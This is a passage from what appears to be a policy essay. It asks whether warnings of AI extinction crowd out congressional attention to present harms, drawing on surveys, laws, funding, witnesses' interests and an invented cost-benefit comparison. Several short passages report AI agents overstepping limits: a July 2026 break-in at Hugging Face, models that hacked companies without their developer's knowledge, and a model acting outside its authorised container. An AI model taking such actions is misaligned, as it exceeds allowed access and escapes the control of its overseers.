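| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, in February, more worried about immediate harms as well. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The correction was sensible because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would reach the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

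The larger June experiment did not repeat the drop. Its result implies a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as May's but leaves a small one possible. It might also matter that each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in May, but all of the statements in June.

Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read, but expected both to have about the same impact. Taken literally, the impact ratings would mean that a threat to humanity's survival matters about as much as misinformation or lost jobs. Many people probably weren't picturing everyone dying when they chose a number. The ratings are therefore a better guide to whether concern changed than to how people would rank the dangers after thinking about them.

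### From a rating to a committee's time

The experiments test whether concern for present harms falls, not whether anyone spends less time on them. A participant could rate both deepfakes and extinction nine out of ten, but a senator with five minutes must choose how to divide that time between the two. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage.

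The result still matters indirectly to legislators, because if extinction headlines don't make voters care less about fraud or bias, members of Congress have as much electoral reason as before to deal with those harms. But the public doesn't choose a committee's witnesses, assign its staff or decide which research gets a grant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes also qualified the claim, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

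The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of AI hype, once accepted the distraction argument but has since dropped it. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Narayanan considered separately whether talk of extinction distracts individuals and whether it distracts the coalitions that lobby on policy, and thought events had supported neither claim. Narayanan wrote that since 2023 the groups worried about safety and those worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's work, though they were unwilling to cooperate. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and claims that association with AI ethics has harmed the cause of AI safety by making some Republicans hostile to the word "safety".

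### Laws, summits and grants

Government decisions test this claim more directly than surveys do. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In the second half of that year, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order and Newsom's decisions as evidence that politicians had not lost interest in present harms. California did not pass a law on catastrophic risk until the following year.

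The pattern continued in September 2026, when the House passed its bill on data centres and electricity costs days after Coxon's warning.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said beforehand that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. They were open about this choice, and critics could dispute it, but present harms still had a minor place at the most prominent AI meeting of the year.

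The effect on funding is harder to judge. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Gebru's institute also got a larger annual grant that August than it had two years earlier. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

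None of this looks like a field losing its funding, but foundations take months to decide on grants, and a field can get more money while its share of the total shrinks. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, has put $336 million into research on AI safety. Some of that might have gone to work on bias if nobody had worried about extinction, but it might equally have gone to malaria nets, which the same movement has long supported. The critics would need evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms, and the grant totals don't provide it.

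Google searches show a similar pattern. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright grew after the warnings of spring 2023. Copyright may still have been crowded out a little, because searches for it tended to dip slightly in weeks when searches about existential risk rose. Most other topics showed no clear effect, but general interest in AI was growing throughout and could have hidden some crowding out.

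Loi and colleagues also describe how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later helped Chuck Schumer run the closed AI forums. This shows access to the Senate, which matters when few congressional staff know much about AI. It's less clear that present harms got less attention as a result. Only one of the nine forums was about doomsday, and others dealt with work, elections and privacy.

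### Whether both claims can be true

Over a longer period, discussion can shift both from extinction to jobs and from jobs to extinction, though it can't do both at once in a single exchange. An international summit might spend most of its time on catastrophe in the same year that a legislature writes laws about deepfakes.

The two complaints could describe successive stages of the same process. A warning of extinction gets headlines, which help lead to a hearing. Researchers who study bias see the coverage and conclude that extinction has taken over. At the hearing, legislators ask about the harms their constituents know, and the witness who gave the warning concludes that nobody wants to discuss extinction. Both would be right about what they saw. Hanna and Bender's example from Congress fits this account. They cite Altman telling senators that AI could go "quite wrong" as a sign of how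 apocalyptic talk misleads regulators. He said it at the May 2023 hearing where Blumenthal had turned Altman's old warning about extinction into a question about unemployment.

A researcher could measure reverse displacement with the same coding scheme as displacement. They would find the questions that open on a familiar harm and count how many shift to catastrophe before anyone has addressed that harm. In the invented hearing described earlier, 28 of the 40 questions were about familiar harms. If two of those shifted to extinction, the rate would be 7%, compared with 50% for displacement. Nobody has published either rate for real hearings.

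Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. As one reader commented under *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, this doesn't prove the reverse, that concern about present harms leaves concern about extinction intact. The experiments included people who had read only about immediate harms, so the same data could help test this.

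Other findings about public opinion are stronger evidence against reverse displacement. People already consider present harms more likely, and when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages against each other, those about existential risk came last. A subject that most voters find remote and unpersuasive is unlikely to displace jobs or children from a politician's agenda. The same findings help explain ordinary displacement, since a member who turns from extinction to jobs is moving towards what voters care about. Reverse displacement is more plausible where voters have little influence, such as in philanthropy, in research and at international summits.

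## Whether legislators are right to put familiar harms first

Voters care more about jobs than about extinction, so a member of Congress who changes the subject to jobs may be doing the right thing. Legislators have limited time, and they could reasonably spend it on harms that they can verify, that affect their constituents, and that they know how to write laws against. Forecasts of the end of the world also have a poor record, and some of the people now making them might profit from the rules they propose.

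Legislators can put familiar harms first without letting them displace testimony on catastrophic risk. A committee can hear a warning, ask how likely the catastrophe is, and then decide to spend the rest of the year on fraud. Without asking that question, it can't know whether its priorities are right.

### Evidence, constituents and remedies

The evidence for familiar harms is better. Banks can count fraud losses, and a court can read a chatbot's conversations with a teenager who died, while experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from below 0.01% to more than 50%. A legislator who acts on fraud is much less likely to be mistaken about the danger than one who acts on catastrophic risk. However, evidence about a disaster that has never happened will be weak whether the danger is large or small, so weak evidence alone doesn't justify a low estimate of the risk.

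Price compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned, without large statistical trials, that seals on the booster rockets could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about one in 100. Cases like this are easy to find in hindsight, and the Challenger engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has designed a superhuman AI system. Still, the case shows that expert judgement can be useful before there are any failures to count.

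The argument from constituents is strongest for people who have already suffered. They may need compensation, or a company to answer for what it did. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama has asked how many bereaved parents the Senate needs to hear from, according to a press release from her office. But legislators also owe their constituents protection from future harm, and extinction would kill all of them. A city council could fairly leave the largest risks to the national government, but Congress has less excuse to do the same because no other American body can pass a national law.

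Congress also has more practice with remedies for familiar harms. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) asks why lawmakers should panic when they could use existing laws. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI leaders of "alarmism without solutions". When an interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he replied that "they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). But a company that slows down alone may lose business to its rivals, and doing it together risks breaking competition law. An antitrust lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown.

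Bessent's complaint about solutions was weaker by December. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block training or releases. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Nobody has shown how well these measures would work against a system more capable than its auditors, so uncertainty about the remedy is still a fair reason for caution.

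Congress also struggles to pass laws against familiar harms. In ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Senator Rick Scott listed unfinished work on election security and the budget, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

### Failed forecasts

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, gave senators a good example of a warning that proved wrong at their closed forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023. Some people had feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the planet. A physicist had published a paper on whether a laboratory experiment might destroy the Earth. The collider started in 2008, and no such disaster followed. Omaar concludes in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that halting physics research over such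 a possibility would have been misguided.

Physicists had a way to check the fear that the collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. For billions of years, particles from space have struck the Earth with more energy than the collider produces, and no black hole has swallowed it. AI researchers have no comparable natural experiment with machines more capable than people.

Past forecasts of extinction are also a biased sample. If one had been right, nobody would be here to record it, so every such forecast that people can look back on has failed. Forecasts of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, which did not happen. Before 2020, many experts correctly warned of a severe pandemic.

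Warnings about AI have a mixed record too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved much as people worried about loss of control had predicted. Given this record, a committee has good reason to question a witness's dates and probabilities, but it can't tell from the record which warnings it can ignore.

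Omaar also recommended preparing for catastrophic risks. Because experts disagree and policymakers can't know who is right, Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most mental tasks), test for it, and plan a response in case somebody built it. Omaar's main complaint was about religious language such as "God-like AI", which can make it harder to discuss how a disaster might happen.

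### Witnesses with money at stake

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 5 October 2026, ahead of the company's expected stock-market listing. He could not understand how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno also cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Moreno wanted to hear more about AI's benefits and its uses in national defence.

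The contradiction Moreno pointed out is real, but it could mean either that Amodei exaggerates the danger or that Anthropic is acting recklessly. A committee would need to examine the warning to find out which. Anthropic could not have solved the problem by keeping quiet, since a company that believes its product might kill its investors misleads them if it doesn't tell them.

An Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggests that the companies wanted political gains before the midterm elections and money from stock-market listings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance or war. She noted that military AI systems "are already used to kill people". Anthropic replied that it had asked for regulation for several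 years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The evidence about motive is mostly timing, which the companies didn't entirely choose, because Jacob Coxon's resignation had prompted much of the debate.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large company can easily bear but a small one may not be able to. For example, if compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would pay twice its revenue.

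That is a sound reason to exempt small developers, as California largely did in its law on the most powerful models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. An exemption that protects competition could therefore leave some of the danger in place. Sacks's objection is mainly about who would pay for a rule, and it doesn't show that the risk is small.

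Companies can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules. In October 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the administration about a White House draft from May that would have required a 60-day government evaluation of advanced models. According to Li Dan (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the senators cited press reports that officials made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If that account is right, the companies privately resisted a version of the regulation they had publicly asked for.

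Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that people most often justify capture by large AI companies by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a light touch. A committee that discounts warnings of extinction because the speaker has an interest should therefore be equally suspicious of these arguments. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capital depends on the start-ups that Amodei's plan might burden. ITIF receives money from technology companies.

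Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped Daniel Kokotajlo write a well-known AI forecast, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that commercial motives can't explain the warnings. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Amodei discussed the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it. Alexander also points out that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

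This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It doesn't settle whether the companies' proposals are in the public interest, because an executive can honestly fear AI and still favour the safeguards that are cheapest for the company. A committee could reasonably give more weight to former employees on whether a danger exists, and ask executives for facts that only they have. It can also hold a company to earlier promises without trusting its motives. In a letter asking three AI companies to pause, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted OpenAI's 2025 commitment to "halt further development" at a critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place.

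Distrust of AI executives does harm if it spreads to everyone who gives the same warning. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians have come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability. Requiring witnesses to disclose their shares in AI companies would be a simple precaution. The House already requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments.

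### Why some harms can't wait for victims

Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press. Waiting for such a moment is slow and sometimes cruel, but it can work for most familiar harms. Legislators see what went wrong, help the victims, and amend the law if their first attempt fails. Nobody could do any of this after human extinction, and a lasting loss of control over AI would probably leave people unable to fix their mistake.

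A legislature that waits for victims could therefore prevent only catastrophes that follow a smaller disaster. Many forecasters expect a smaller one first, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused alarm without killing anyone. A legislature might reasonably wait for such warnings if it decided in advance which ones would make it act. Otherwise, each new incident can look too minor to justify a law.

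Price's rule for such cases is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worst disasters deserve attention even when they are unlikely. Emergency room doctors use similar reasoning when they test many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts instead set a high bar for conviction, because convicting an innocent person is so serious. Price concludes that dismissing a warning of extinction requires a very strong case, and that experts who dismiss one should consider how likely they are to be wrong.

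Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit for acceptable risk. Even sceptical forecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance, which is 12,000 times higher. The comparison is shaky, because one flight lasts a few hours and the forecast covers the rest of the century. Airlines also became this safe partly by learning from crashes.

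A common objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could block anything by naming a terrible enough outcome, however tiny its probability. Price replies that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny. This is a good reply to someone who accepts a risk of 1% or 10%, but a weaker one to someone who shares LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%.

The rule more clearly supports investigating a danger than passing any particular law. Emergency rooms, similarly, test most people with chest pain but don't operate on all of them. The same low threshold for investigation applies to the dangers of regulation. Bessent fears losing America's lead to China. If a hostile government with the most powerful AI could do catastrophic damage, a committee should examine that possibility as seriously as loss of control.

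### An invented comparison of two bills

Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee has time for only one of two bills. The first would make chatbots safer and would almost certainly save 200 lives a year, or 4,000 over 20 years. The second would require safeguards for the most powerful models. Without it, there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 300 million people in the country within 20 years. The bill would reduce that chance to 0.99%.

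The expected number of lives saved by the second bill is the population, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the fraction of that chance the bill removes:

300,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 30,000

That is more than seven times as many as the first bill saves, without counting foreigners or future generations. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the two uncertain numbers.

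| Chance of catastrophe without the bill | Bill has no effect | Bill removes a hundredth of the risk | Bill removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 0 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The chatbot bill, which saves 4,000 lives, is expected to save more than the second bill in every cell of the second column and in three other cells. The two bills break even when the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the fraction of that risk the second bill removes equals one in 75,000. Someone who puts the chance at 0.12% should therefore prefer the second bill if it removes more than about 1.1% of the risk. If it removes none, even someone who puts the chance at 10% should prefer the chatbot bill. A badly designed law could also increase the risk. If it drove research to a less careful country and raised the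 risk from 1% to 1.01%, expected deaths would rise by 30,000.

A committee should therefore ask both how likely a catastrophe is and how much a bill would reduce the risk. The second question may be harder, because experts have published many estimates of the danger but very few of how much an audit or a waiting period would reduce it.

Expected lives saved isn't the only reasonable measure of a bill. In the original example, the second bill has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and otherwise saves nobody. A legislator might prefer to save 4,000 lives almost certainly, particularly if the probabilities are guesses. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe the opposite view, common among people who study extinction risk, that even a very small reduction in that risk is extremely valuable. A committee can't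 use arithmetic to choose between these attitudes, but it can calculate when the choice matters. A bill that would remove a tenth of a 10% risk has a one-in-100 chance of saving the whole country, and rejecting it requires a very strong preference for certainty.

### Measures that serve both

Some laws would help with both kinds of harm, but only if they explicitly cover both. A requirement to report serious incidents could cover a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and an agent that escaped its test environment. Outside testers could check a model for both dangers, and whistleblower protections would help an employee who noticed either. Britt, who campaigns on children's safety, joined three other senators in a letter describing how public disclosure about security and user safety helps outside evaluators assess a model's risks.

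Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen go further and hypothesize that existing AI could make a catastrophe more likely without escaping human control. They call such a danger a "risk factor". Rivalry over AI might push powerful countries towards war, or disinformation might make it harder for a country to respond to a pandemic. If they are right, a law against disinformation might also reduce the risk of extinction. But the idea doesn't help legislators much in setting priorities, because almost any serious social problem could count as a risk factor.

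Other measures address mostly familiar harms or mostly catastrophic ones. Retraining laid-off workers, removing fake nude pictures and making data centres pay for grid upgrades would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI. Fraud victims would get little help from a limit on the computing power that companies use to automate AI research. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* reports that AI executives have asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This measure is also aimed almost entirely at catastrophe, since a terrorist could use the DNA to make a pathogen.

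Legislators therefore do not always have to choose between familiar harms and catastrophic risk. A committee could begin with incident reporting and outside testing, which address both, without first deciding which danger matters more. It would still have to choose when it considered measures that address only one, and even a law that addresses both takes staff time to write.

### Procedures for hearing both

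A hearing on a single subject is the simplest way to keep a warning from being displaced by familiar harms. Congress held one on nuclear war in 1959, and senators held one on "rogue" AI in September 2026. Witnesses at both could explain the danger at length, although no major law had followed from the AI hearing by early December. These examples can't show how much the format helped, because a chair who schedules such a hearing is already interested in the subject. Legislators can also use a single-subject hearing as an excuse to avoid the topic everywhere else.

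A committee could instead reserve time at a general hearing, for instance by using the extended questioning that House rules already allow. In the 2019 impeachment hearings on President Trump, the House Intelligence Committee gave each side up to 45 minutes at a time and let staff lawyers ask questions, so a questioner could pursue one point through several answers. No study seems to have tested whether extended questioning would reduce displacement in AI hearings, but reserving even 20 minutes for catastrophic risk would prevent a change of questioner from ending the subject after five minutes.

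Written questions help legislators see exactly what a company has left unanswered. On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and colleagues wrote to ask Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter, also published by his office, Casar complained that Anthropic had released no logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.

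That is Casar's judgement, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some details. Still, anyone can compare his list of questions with the company's answers, which is much harder to do with a conversation. As the exchange also shows, individual members can't compel a reply to a letter, so a committee with a subpoena has a better chance of getting the logs.

Permanent technical advisers would help members ask better questions and judge the answers. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), one critic lists "deficient government expertise" among the ways to get AI governance wrong. Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment published *The Effects of Nuclear War* in 1979 at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The study examined what attacks of different sizes would do to American and Soviet society, which is good evidence that in-house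 experts can analyze a catastrophe in detail without recent victims to study. It is much less clear whether the study changed any senator's vote.

The federal government does have some technical capacity of its own through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates some companies' models. But the pre-release review that President Trump set up in 2026 is voluntary, and five Democratic senators complained in August that its standards were opaque (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Congress can't rely on such reviews for advice if it doesn't know what the examiners test or what they find.

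Congress can also require the government to assess catastrophic risks whether or not a witness raises them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to report on threats that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction. RAND published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

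The law succeeded in putting AI catastrophe into an official report without a disaster or a famous witness. It is harder to point to an AI bill or hearing that resulted from the report. Britain's official list of national risks did not make the country ready for Covid-19 either. The American law also requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next isn't due until 2033. For AI, a yearly assessment would be more useful, especially if a committee had to question its authors in public and reply in writing to their findings.
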